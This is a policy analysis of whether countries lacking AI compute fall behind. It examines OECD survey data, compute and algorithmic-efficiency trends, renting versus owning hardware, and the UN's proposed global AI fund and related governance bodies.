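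If the invented country rents compute from its neighbour, the emissions count towards the neighbour's total, even though the work is done for the invented country. The OECD cites a similar problem with companies, some of which have reportedly moved computing to the cloud and so shifted the emissions from mandatory to voluntary reporting. A government could likewise lower its official footprint by renting abroad without reducing total emissions, and could even increase them if the neighbour burns more coal.

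The 2026 summit in New Delhi also emphasised energy efficiency, which was one of its seven themes. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), as did the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. They recognised AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources and stressed the importance of energy-efficient systems. The summit produced voluntary guiding principles on "resilient, innovative, and efficient" AI and a playbook on resilient infrastructure. The declaration endorses the principles in general terms but only takes note of the playbook.

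The AI Impact Summit's declaration links efficiency to access, saying that affordable systems may let more people use AI and speed up local innovation. This is a sensible argument for a country with little compute, because a model that needs half as many chips costs less to run and uses less power. But lower costs can also increase use, which offsets some of the energy saved (a rebound effect). The summit set no limit or target for total energy use, and the declaration does not mention emissions or climate. A government could follow it by making data centres more efficient and still use more electricity for AI every year.

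## Does a shortage of compute hold countries back?

International work on compute assumes that countries without enough of it will fall behind. The argument has four steps:

1. Better AI needs more compute.
2. A few companies and countries have most of the compute.
3. Those without it cannot build AI or adapt it to their needs.
4. They therefore lose economic growth and influence.

In its blueprint, the OECD gave figures for the first two steps of the argument and presented the last two as risks. The evidence is much better for the first two steps. A country can also have too little compute for one purpose and plenty for another, so whether a shortage holds it back depends on what it is trying to do.

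### The growth of training compute

The OECD took its figures on training compute from two studies. The first, OpenAI's 2018 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. The starting point was AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained in less than a week on two graphics cards.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found slower growth than OpenAI had, using a sample of 123 systems instead of 15. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months. After that it doubled about every 6 months for most systems, and from late 2015 about every 10 months for a separate group of very large ones. Growth looked steeper in OpenAI's analysis because it drew a single line from AlexNet, an ordinary system for its time, to AlphaGo Zero,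 one of the very large ones. The 10-month figure is based on only 16 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the two groups were distinct.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from higher spending.

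A government that spends the same sum on chips every year falls further behind the largest training runs. After three years, its annual purchase is about 3.3 times as powerful as its first, while those runs have grown 125-fold.

But the largest training runs do not always produce the best models. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than a fifth of that. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, though he also calls compute an important basis for AI research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

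### Getting the same result with less

How fast do algorithms improve? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, then fitted a simple formula:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. They then measured how fast b had risen among leading models, and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. On the same scale, leading models improved by 0.55 points a year, and about 0.3 points of that would have come without extra compute.

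The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama generation supplies k, the estimates run from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

For a country with a small cluster, efficiency gains mostly mean that it can match today's models later. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a government has only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP available, the amount used to pretrain Beam. The government needs training to become 28 times more efficient, which takes just under two years if efficiency grows sixfold a year and about three years if it grows threefold. By then the leaders will have better models, since they benefit from the same algorithms and have more compute.

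The wait may be longer than this, because some improvements work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding other researchers' results to their own. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits increase with compute. The larger was the switch to the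 transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It was 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, but it is still a good reason not to apply the sixfold rate to a university cluster. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varied.

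Finding better algorithms also takes compute, since researchers have to test them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this in their model of AI progress, so that less investment in compute also slows algorithmic progress. This is a bigger problem for leading countries than for those that follow them, which can copy any published method.

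MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for developers matching capabilities that others have already reached. It looks at the model that matched each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The figure probably depends a lot on a few models, such as Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do and were therefore easy to match with less. Some of the models that needed little compute may also have learned from the outputs of larger ones, in which case they needed so little only because other developers had already trained the larger models.

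### DeepSeek and free models

The best-known case of catching up is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that training the underlying model, V3, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent. By the usual formula for language models, the training used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Beam's pretraining. Epoch AI (2026) describes R1 and similar Chinese models as closing in on American models released only months earlier.

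*Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site that argues for publicly controlled AI, cites DeepSeek's R1 as proof that developers can build very capable models with less compute than many American companies use. But DeepSeek's technical report says that the training cost it gives leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. R1 is good evidence that a skilled company can get close to the leaders with less compute than they use, but much weaker evidence about what a country with neither the chips nor the researchers can do.

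For most countries, R1's free availability for download probably matters more. Training V3 took 2,048 GPUs, but the finished model can run on one server with eight GPUs if they have enough memory. A ministry that wants a chatbot for farmers can adapt a model like this instead of training one, so the third step of the argument is wrong as a general claim. Even training from scratch is possible for models of modest size, such as the Romanian ones trained on four GPUs.

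Running models is also getting cheaper. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Better algorithms account for only about a threefold fall a year among open-weight models, an estimate based on just two tests and a few models. The rest comes from hardware, pricing and developers who spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. A country that only uses models benefits from all of these.

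Total demand for compute may still rise because of the rebound effect. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. A country whose companies start using agents heavily could easily need more compute despite that gain.

### Universities against companies

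The best evidence of a compute divide comes from within countries. The OECD cites *The De-democratization of AI*, a 2020 study by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They examined how authorship changed after the sudden rise of deep learning in 2012, using conferences outside AI to estimate how it would have changed otherwise. Large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at AI conferences, while the presence of universities ranked between 201 and 500 fell. The companies published more papers on their own, and when they worked with universities, they mostly chose elite ones.

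Ahmed and Wahed make a good case that deep learning changed who publishes AI research, but a less convincing one that compute was the reason. They inferred the role of compute partly from the text of the papers they studied, not from records of who had which machines. Companies also had more data and could hire professors away with higher salaries, which might explain the change.

Later studies are more mixed. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their hardware, then tested what such hardware could do. A language model with a billion parameters was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With better settings, Khandelwal's team could train it on four GPUs in 18 days. Academics can do more than people often assume, but they cannot run many experiments if each one takes 18 days.

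Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for a 2023 report, *The Main Resource is the Human*. The respondents generally considered talent a bigger constraint than compute.

Important research can also require little compute. OpenAI's 2018 article lists several influential results that did, including the paper that introduced the transformer. The transformer training run it lists took about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute, and a single H100 could do it in about seven hours. Researchers at Google surely ran many other experiments first, but many universities would still have had enough compute for all of them.

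A lack of compute probably keeps most academics from studying the largest models by training them. That is a loss, since outsiders then have to rely on companies' accounts of how those models work. But countries are not necessarily in the same position, because they usually have companies as well as universities.

### The OECD's survey

In the OECD's 2022 survey, 52 per cent of respondents said they had trouble getting enough compute, 30 per cent said they did not, and 18 per cent did not know. Asked about the main barriers, 44 per cent named cost, 20 per cent expertise, 13 per cent availability and 5 per cent the suitability of the compute on offer.

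These figures are much weaker than they look, because only 77 of the survey's 118 respondents answered the question about trouble getting compute. The 52 per cent is therefore about 40 people. If none of those who skipped the question had trouble, the share among all respondents would be 34 per cent.

The OECD also didn't draw a random sample, and people who were short of compute had more reason to reply. Nearly two-thirds of respondents worked for organisations with more than 250 people. About 24 per cent were from the United States and 14 per cent from Canada, but only 2 per cent, or two or three people, were from Africa, so the survey can't show whether poorer countries have a worse shortage. It took place in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

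The same caution applies to the answers about barriers. More than three times as many people named cost as named availability. If that is typical, most users could get the compute if they had the money, and a grant might help them as much as a new national machine would.

### Renting abroad

Whether a country needs its own compute depends mostly on how well renting works. The invented country with the crop-disease service did best by buying a few GPUs and renting the rest, but that calculation covered only cost. The case for having compute at home rests on delay, the law and the risk of losing access.

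Delay is the weakest of these reasons for most uses. A signal needs at least 60 milliseconds to go from Nairobi to Frankfurt and back, which hardly matters when a chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer. That delay matters more for live speech and may be too long for a factory robot. For training, delay to the user is irrelevant, and sending even a text collection the size of Beam's, around 95 terabytes, would take only about nine days over a one-gigabit connection.

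The law is a better reason to have compute at home, but it mainly concerns sensitive data such as hospital and tax records, so it justifies a modest amount of domestic compute and not necessarily a training cluster. Governments can also agree that data stored in one country will stay under another's jurisdiction. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, where a treaty gives them protection similar to an embassy's.

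A provider or its government could also cut the country off, as has happened to companies. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. These were services such as email, not AI training, but a cloud provider could cut off access to GPUs in the same way.

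Building a data centre in India would not have solved Nayara's problem, because Microsoft controlled the service wherever the servers were. Owning the machines, or using several providers in different countries, protects against a cut-off.

But owned machines lose value quickly. At the recent rate of improvement, the same money buys about seven times as much performance after five years. A sensible compromise for many governments would be to own enough compute to keep essential services running in an emergency and rent compute for training, where an interruption is expensive but not dangerous.

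Renting also requires that someone has compute to spare. This seems true for now, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, but it expects that their share could grow much larger within a few years. If it does, smaller customers could face higher prices or long waits, and countries that rely on renting would have a stronger case for buying.

### Electricity, skills and demand

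Some countries would benefit little from more chips because they lack other necessities, such as electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power uses about 0.9 TWh of electricity a year, more than Chad generates. Electricity rarely limits small projects, though. Sixty GPUs need roughly 40 kilowatts plus cooling, which a university can usually supply, with a generator if necessary.

A lack of skills is more likely to be the problem at that scale. In the OECD's survey, lack of expertise was the second most common barrier even among people who knew about AI compute. It would probably rank higher among those who did not.

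Demand can also be missing, as in China. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing capacity stood unused. That figure is a trade-press estimate and may be too high. Local governments and state-backed companies had rushed to build AI data centres, often in remote areas with cheap land and electricity. Many were meant for training, but demand was moving towards inference, for which customers preferred sites closer to cities. A country with fewer engineers and a smaller AI industry than China could presumably make the same mistake more easily.

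Machines can be idle even when people need compute, as with the unshared university GPUs in the invented country. Before buying more, a government should find out whether its machines are idle because of their location, their price, the rules for using them or a lack of users.

### Do countries lose growth and influence?

Very little evidence connects a country's compute to its economic growth. Rich countries have more AI chips, but they also have more of almost everything else, and companies build data centres where their customers are. A correlation between compute and growth would therefore be weak evidence that compute causes growth.

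The closest thing to a test is a 2015 study in which Amy Apon and colleagues compared American universities with and without their own high-performance computers. Those with the machines were more efficient at producing research in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science or economics. Few historians use a supercomputer, so the result for history suggests that universities with these machines are better in other ways too. The study also predates the AI boom, so it is only weak evidence that owning compute is an advantage.

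The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a historical reason to doubt the fourth step. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and that broad engineering education let them do so. If AI is similar, a country can gain a lot from models that others trained. It would need owned or rented compute to run them and many people who can apply them.

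AI may not follow the historical pattern, because a company that uses it through the internet depends on the provider every day, whereas a factory owner who bought a steam engine could keep using it whatever the maker did. Models with downloadable weights are more like the steam engine. The fourth step is therefore more plausible if the best models stop being available for download and the gap between them and those that can be downloaded grows.

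Influence is even harder to measure. The countries that train the leading models have more say over how those models behave and who may use them. But a national compute programme would not give most governments that kind of influence. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, about ten times what a 100-megawatt site could hold. *Public AI* says that most national efforts cannot compete at the frontier and recommends that countries work together instead. A smaller programme could still give a country some control over how AI works in its own language and public services.

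### Does public compute help the dominant suppliers?

Even where the shortage is real, public money may not fix it. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about public compute, by which they mean any programme that uses government funds to give people access. They found that most programmes serve researchers and that they come in four forms, each with its own weakness:

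| Form | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose public machines | EuroHPC | May spread money too thinly |
| Public machines for AI | Britain's AI Research Resource | May entrench monopolies if the government does nothing else about the market |
| Networks of smaller sites | Open Cloud Compute in India | Nobody has tried it on a very large scale |
| Vouchers for commercial clouds | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | May simply subsidise the biggest companies |

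Public spending on compute could strengthen firms that are already dominant. A government that builds a public cluster will probably buy the chips from Nvidia, and recipients of compute vouchers will probably spend them with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A start-up that writes its software for one company's cloud may stay there after the voucher runs out, in which case public money will have helped that company gain a customer.

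Davies and Vipra recommend keeping industry lobbyists away from the planning, attaching conditions to the use of public machines, and combining public compute with measures against market concentration. They do not conclude that governments should stop providing compute. Keeping suppliers at a distance is difficult because governments need their technical advice, as the OECD did.

Advocates of public compute reply that critics judge it by the wrong goal. *Public AI* argues that governments should aim to reduce their dependence on commercial systems and support work that benefits the public, rather than try to match those systems. It concedes that some dependence is unavoidable, particularly for chips, and treats public control as a matter of degree. For instance, a public cluster of Nvidia GPUs still depends on Nvidia, but its owner can decide who uses it and on what terms.

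This is a reasonable reply for publicly owned machines, but it works less well for vouchers, because the provider still owns the machines and sets most of the terms. If the researchers would otherwise have rented from Amazon, a public cluster takes business away from it. If they would have had no compute at all, the chip supplier gains a sale. Even then, the public may get good value, especially if the government requires users to publish the models they train. Anyone could then download them, including people in countries that had no machines to train them on.

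## Why did the United Nations take up access to compute?

The UN took up compute while asking which countries AI would leave behind. The OECD's experts had approached compute as economic planners, asking how much a country has and whether it is enough. UN officials and their advisers started from the fact that most developing countries had little part in building AI or writing rules for it, and they treated compute as one of several things these countries lacked. They mainly proposed a fund rather than a set of statistics, and more than two years later the fund still doesn't exist.

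### The Advisory Body and the missing countries

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 but did not form it until October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. Members of the High-level Advisory Body on AI served in a personal capacity and gave their final advice in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

The best-known evidence in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, concerns countries' participation in AI governance rather than their access to compute. The report examines seven AI agreements and statements from outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI Principles and the Bletchley summit declaration. Seven countries had joined all seven, while 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in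 the group for Western Europe and similar countries.

Part of this contrast comes from the sample. One of the seven texts was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven. The Advisory Body also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, which involved nearly every country. The figure of 118 still fairly indicates how little say most governments had outside the UN. It also helped the UN's own case for a role in AI governance, because the UN has 193 members.

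A country left out of negotiations does not necessarily need GPUs. The Advisory Body linked exclusion to compute through "missed uses", the benefits people never get from AI because they lack trust in it or the means to use it. Guterres later added that officials with some hands-on technical experience can participate properly in negotiations on AI standards. This is a good argument for training officials, but it gives less support for buying chips.

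The Advisory Body's main statistic on compute was that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large AI models. It admitted that this was only a proxy, because most such clusters have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI. The claim also depends on whether China counts as a developing country. The UN usually groups it with developing countries, and it had two machines in the top 20 of the Top500 list that year. The later counts of cloud regions are better evidence that developing countries have little AI compute.

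### A network and a fund

The Advisory Body made two proposals that involve compute. One was a network of UN-affiliated centres that would offer expertise, computing time and training data to researchers and social entrepreneurs in places short of all three. The other was a global fund for AI, which would collect money and in-kind donations and use them to provide shared computing for training and adapting models, among other things.

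The fund's purpose was to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning to provide a minimum for those at the bottom without limiting those at the top. This was a much smaller and more realistic aim than closing the divide. The advisers wrote that they were not promising compute that even the richest countries and companies struggled to get, and that more compute might not always be the answer.

They wanted a new fund because they found no existing one with enough money and the right mandate. The UN already had pooled funds, including one for the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030) that supports digital projects. But these funds had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI, and did not always pay governments directly.

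### What states agreed to, and what they softened

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report. The Compact is an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1 and, like the Assembly's resolutions on AI, is not legally binding.

In the Compact, governments accepted the Advisory Body's ideas for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. They also promised partnerships to widen access to open models, open training data and compute, and said they would use existing mechanisms to build up high-performance computing in developing countries. Almost every government has therefore agreed that access to compute is a matter for international co-operation. But neither the Compact nor UNESCO's 2021 text specifies how much compute should be provided, by when, or who should pay.

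States were more careful about the fund. The Advisory Body had recommended creating one, but in the Compact states instead asked Guterres to report on "innovative voluntary financing options" that would complement existing UN funds and take the Advisory Body's recommendation into account. This wording let potential donors support the idea without promising anything. "Voluntary" ruled out assessed contributions, and "complement" allowed a sceptical government to argue that the existing funds were enough.

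### Five tiers and a minimum

Guterres answered in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). He sorted countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" based on their compute, data, skills, strategies, international ties and digital economies. The table gives the parts about compute and money.

| Tier | Typical compute | Likely sources of money |
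|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Very little, with unreliable power and internet | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic machines in universities or government | Much the same as tier 0 |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or mid-sized cluster | Development banks and public-private partnerships as well |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | National platforms and advanced cloud services | A similar mix, with more room for private capital |
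| 4, "AI developers" | Enough at home to train large general-purpose models | Largely private equity and debt |

The tiers help match a country to a type of finance. A tier 0 country can't repay a commercial loan for a data centre that earns nothing, so it needs grants. But the tiers have no numerical thresholds, and Guterres did not say which countries belong in which. The invented country with the crop-disease service, which has an AI strategy and 60 GPUs in three universities, would probably be in tier 1. The fund is mainly for countries with less than that.

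To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some compute, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. It also needs a national strategy and international partners. For compute, he suggests a small amount of local capacity, supplemented by cloud services. This is sensible for a country whose engineers are still learning, because they can practise on local machines without the country tying up much money in hardware.

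Guterres expected this minimum to be of similar scale in every country, at least at first. That is reasonable for the cost of a strategy, a small team and a first cluster, but less so for the number of people who would share them. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and Ethiopia over 130 million, so one Ethiopian university would use all the capacity of a cluster that could serve every interested person in Tuvalu.

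The definition also gives no quantity, such as a number of GPUs or hours of computing time. The OECD's blueprint has the same problem, but it matters more here because Guterres wants to tie some payments to results, and a fund can't easily pay for reaching a minimum that nobody has defined. A published AI strategy would be the easiest milestone to verify, but also the easiest to meet without helping anyone to use AI. According to the United Nations, 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked one in 2024.

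### What $1 billion to $3 billion would buy

Guterres proposed starting the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion, to help a group of countries move from tier 0 towards tier 1 over two to four years. His report gives no calculation for this range.

It also does not give the number of countries in the group. The UN counts 92 vulnerable states, which are the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. Not all of them are in tier 0, so the table also shows two smaller groups, the 44 countries that the UN then classed as least developed and a hypothetical first round of 20.

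| Countries sharing the fund | Each country's share of $1 billion | Each country's share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | $10.9 million | $32.6 million |
| 44 | $22.7 million | $68.2 million |
| 20 | $50 million | $150 million |

Spread over 92 countries and four years, the smaller fund would have $2.7 million a year for each country. That would have to cover everything, including salaries, courses, data collection and the fund's own administration.

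A commercial data centre costs far more. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site costs $5 billion to $6 billion, so the full $3 billion would pay for about half of one, and $1 billion for a sixth to a fifth. Huang has reasons to quote a high figure, since most of the money would go to Nvidia. Even at half his price, $3 billion would buy only one 100-megawatt site for all 92 countries. At its mid-2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about four weeks.

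This comparison shows that the fund could not make any country a serious competitor in training leading models, which was never its purpose. A fairer test is whether it could pay for the modest uses Guterres has in mind. Compute is one of the four things in his minimum, so suppose each country spends a quarter of its share on it. With 92 countries, that is $2.7 million to $8.2 million each. The invented country's plan cost just under $1.5 million a year, so the money would pay for such a plan for almost two years at the lower end and about five and a half at the upper end.

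The sum is small for an AI company but not for a government starting from almost nothing. Compute may not be the best use of it, because a lack of engineers or electricity may hold many of these countries back more than a lack of compute does.

### Where the money would come from

The fund would rely mainly on grants from governments and foundations, but Guterres also looked for new sources of money because aid budgets were under pressure.

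One idea is that large technology platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, a cost the United Nations describes as almost imperceptible to customers. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion in a year would require $6 trillion of transactions, several times the annual sales of a company like Amazon. Payment networks handle sums of that size, so the target could be reached only if they take part.

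The precedent Guterres cites is not very encouraging either. A charge on airline tickets has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006, but this took almost two decades and is less than the fund's upper target. In France, which led the scheme, passengers have to pay the charge as a tax, whereas the technology companies could stop donating at any time.

Another idea is to sell bonds. Gavi, an international vaccine programme, has sold bonds backed by pledges that donor countries make for 10 to 20 years. It spends the proceeds immediately, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. Guterres thought bonds would be particularly suitable for data centres.

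Bonds seem less suitable for data centres than for vaccines. A child vaccinated this year is protected sooner, so it is worth paying interest to have the money early. The same money buys better chips each year, which is a reason to wait, and donors could still be paying for chips long after they became obsolete. Bonds would make more sense for the building and its power supply, which last longer, or for training people.

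Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI. This would probably appeal to finance ministries, but it only frees money that the country would otherwise have repaid. A government close to default lacks the cash to repay its creditors, so it would have to find the money for GPUs elsewhere.

### What has happened since

By late November 2026, the Advisory Body's four proposals that matter most for compute had fared very differently:

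| Proposal in 2024 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| An independent scientific panel | At work, with 40 members |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | One session held, the next due in May 2027 |
| A capacity development network | Governments have begun to form one |
| A global fund for AI | No fund |

The General Assembly set up the expert panel and the annual dialogue in 2025 through resolution 79/325, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). They cost a tiny fraction of what Guterres wants for the fund, so it is not surprising that governments agreed to them first.

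Guterres was still asking for the money in February 2026, when he told the New Delhi summit that the General Assembly had "encouraged" him to call for the fund and that its target was now $3 billion, the top of his earlier range. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he called this less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true of a handful of the largest companies. He reported more progress on the network, saying that member states had responded to his call to form it.

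Encouragement falls well short of a decision to create a fund or pay into one, and no government seems to have publicly pledged anything. On 23 November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal by Guterres. He leaves office at the end of December, so the proposal is about to lose its main advocate.

### The Global Dialogue and the scientific panel

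The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its mandate includes closing digital divides "between and within countries", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Delegations came from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because nearly all of them belong to UNESCO, which negotiated its AI recommendation in 2021, but the Dialogue was probably the first meeting devoted to governing AI that most of them had attended.

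The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed computing power among the "persistent divides" that shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. They called sustained investment essential, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they stressed building capacity and "not access alone". The two diplomats' summary was not a negotiated agreement and did not commit anyone to provide money or computing hardware. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on anything substantial.

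The scientific panel has made a more modest case for compute. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven broad areas covered by the panel's preliminary report of July 2026, from the science of AI to child safety, and compute is not one of them. In November the panel published a brief on capacity-building. The summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says that compute, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story".

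The panel's main conclusion was that countries can benefit from AI without building leading models. They can use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrower ones for particular tasks. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that the panel found developers can adapt language models at modest cost using open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The panel considered data the most reusable investment and currently the least funded.

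If the panel is right, a quarter of the fund may be too much to spend on compute, at least at first. A good set of texts in a national language is still useful when the next model comes out, whereas a GPU loses much of its value within a few years. Following the panel's advice would still mean renting compute, which is a yearly expense.

### Shared regional machines

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Participants suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies create regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres also saw safety as a reason to invest in capacity, because a country needs some of its own to test whether AI systems work safely in its languages and conditions. These tests mostly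 involve running finished models, so they don't need much compute.

Pooling suits small countries because their needs rarely peak at the same time. Suppose five island states each use 20 GPUs on average and 50 at the busiest times. If each buys enough for its own peak, together they own 250 GPUs that are in use 40 per cent of the time. A shared pool of 150 would be in use 67 per cent of the time. At the prices in the invented country's plan, owning is cheaper than renting when use is above 61 per cent, so only the shared pool would be cheaper than the cloud.

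The five states would then have to agree on who waits when several of them need the machines at once, and the government that hosts the machines could cut off the others. Five neighbours could still settle these issues more easily than 193 UN members. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends such "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool machines and expertise. One of its examples is an African initiative that prices its services in local currencies, which removes the exchange-rate risk of renting from abroad.

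### The United States, China and the developing countries

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the American government is wary of a larger UN role. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was speaking in a debate about the risks of advanced AI, not about the fund, which is voluntary and has no governing power. Still, a government with this attitude is unlikely to be the fund's first large donor, though American companies could contribute on their own.

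China is friendlier towards the UN. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel, said in Geneva that uneven AI infrastructure left developing countries without enough capacity to assess AI systems and set standards. He added that China was building that capacity through the UN and that open-source AI suited local needs, according to a Xinhua report from the meeting. China also has its own channel, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*).

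China can offer models and training more easily than compute. Its companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they want more for themselves. Models cost almost nothing to copy, and countries that adapt Chinese ones may become customers for other Chinese technology.

The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, has long asked richer countries for finance and technology in many kinds of negotiations, and its members would receive most of the fund's money. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, often supports the group with research, and its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) illustrates the argument. The statement calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for these countries and asks for results that are funded and that others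 can audit. It also warns that these countries could become dependent on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data.

### Would the fund do any good?

The fund's size is a problem mainly because countries would have to keep their machines running after it ends. Guterres wants the fund to be temporary, with an exit strategy, but the machines would still need electricity, engineers and eventually replacement. He argues that a country in tier 1 will find it easier to get development finance. But he also says private investors are still extremely hard to attract at tier 1, so the country would depend on development banks and its own budget. This is manageable if the minimum stays small, since most governments could find $1.5 million a year but could not cover the running costs of a large national data centre built by a donor.

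The objection that a new fund would duplicate others is more awkward, because Guterres makes much of the case for it himself. He proposes a fund while warning that new AI funds may compete with one another, duplicate administrative work and misjudge what countries need. An African summit had already resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent.

He replies that many such announcements have no clear source of money, and that they leave gaps. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing. He also proposes a platform where funders would share their plans, agree on common measures and avoid paying for the same project twice. The gaps are real, but they are a reason to create a fund that concentrates on those 48 states. Governments could start with the platform, which needs no fund and would cost much less.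 On its own, though, it would help only countries that some donor already wanted to support.

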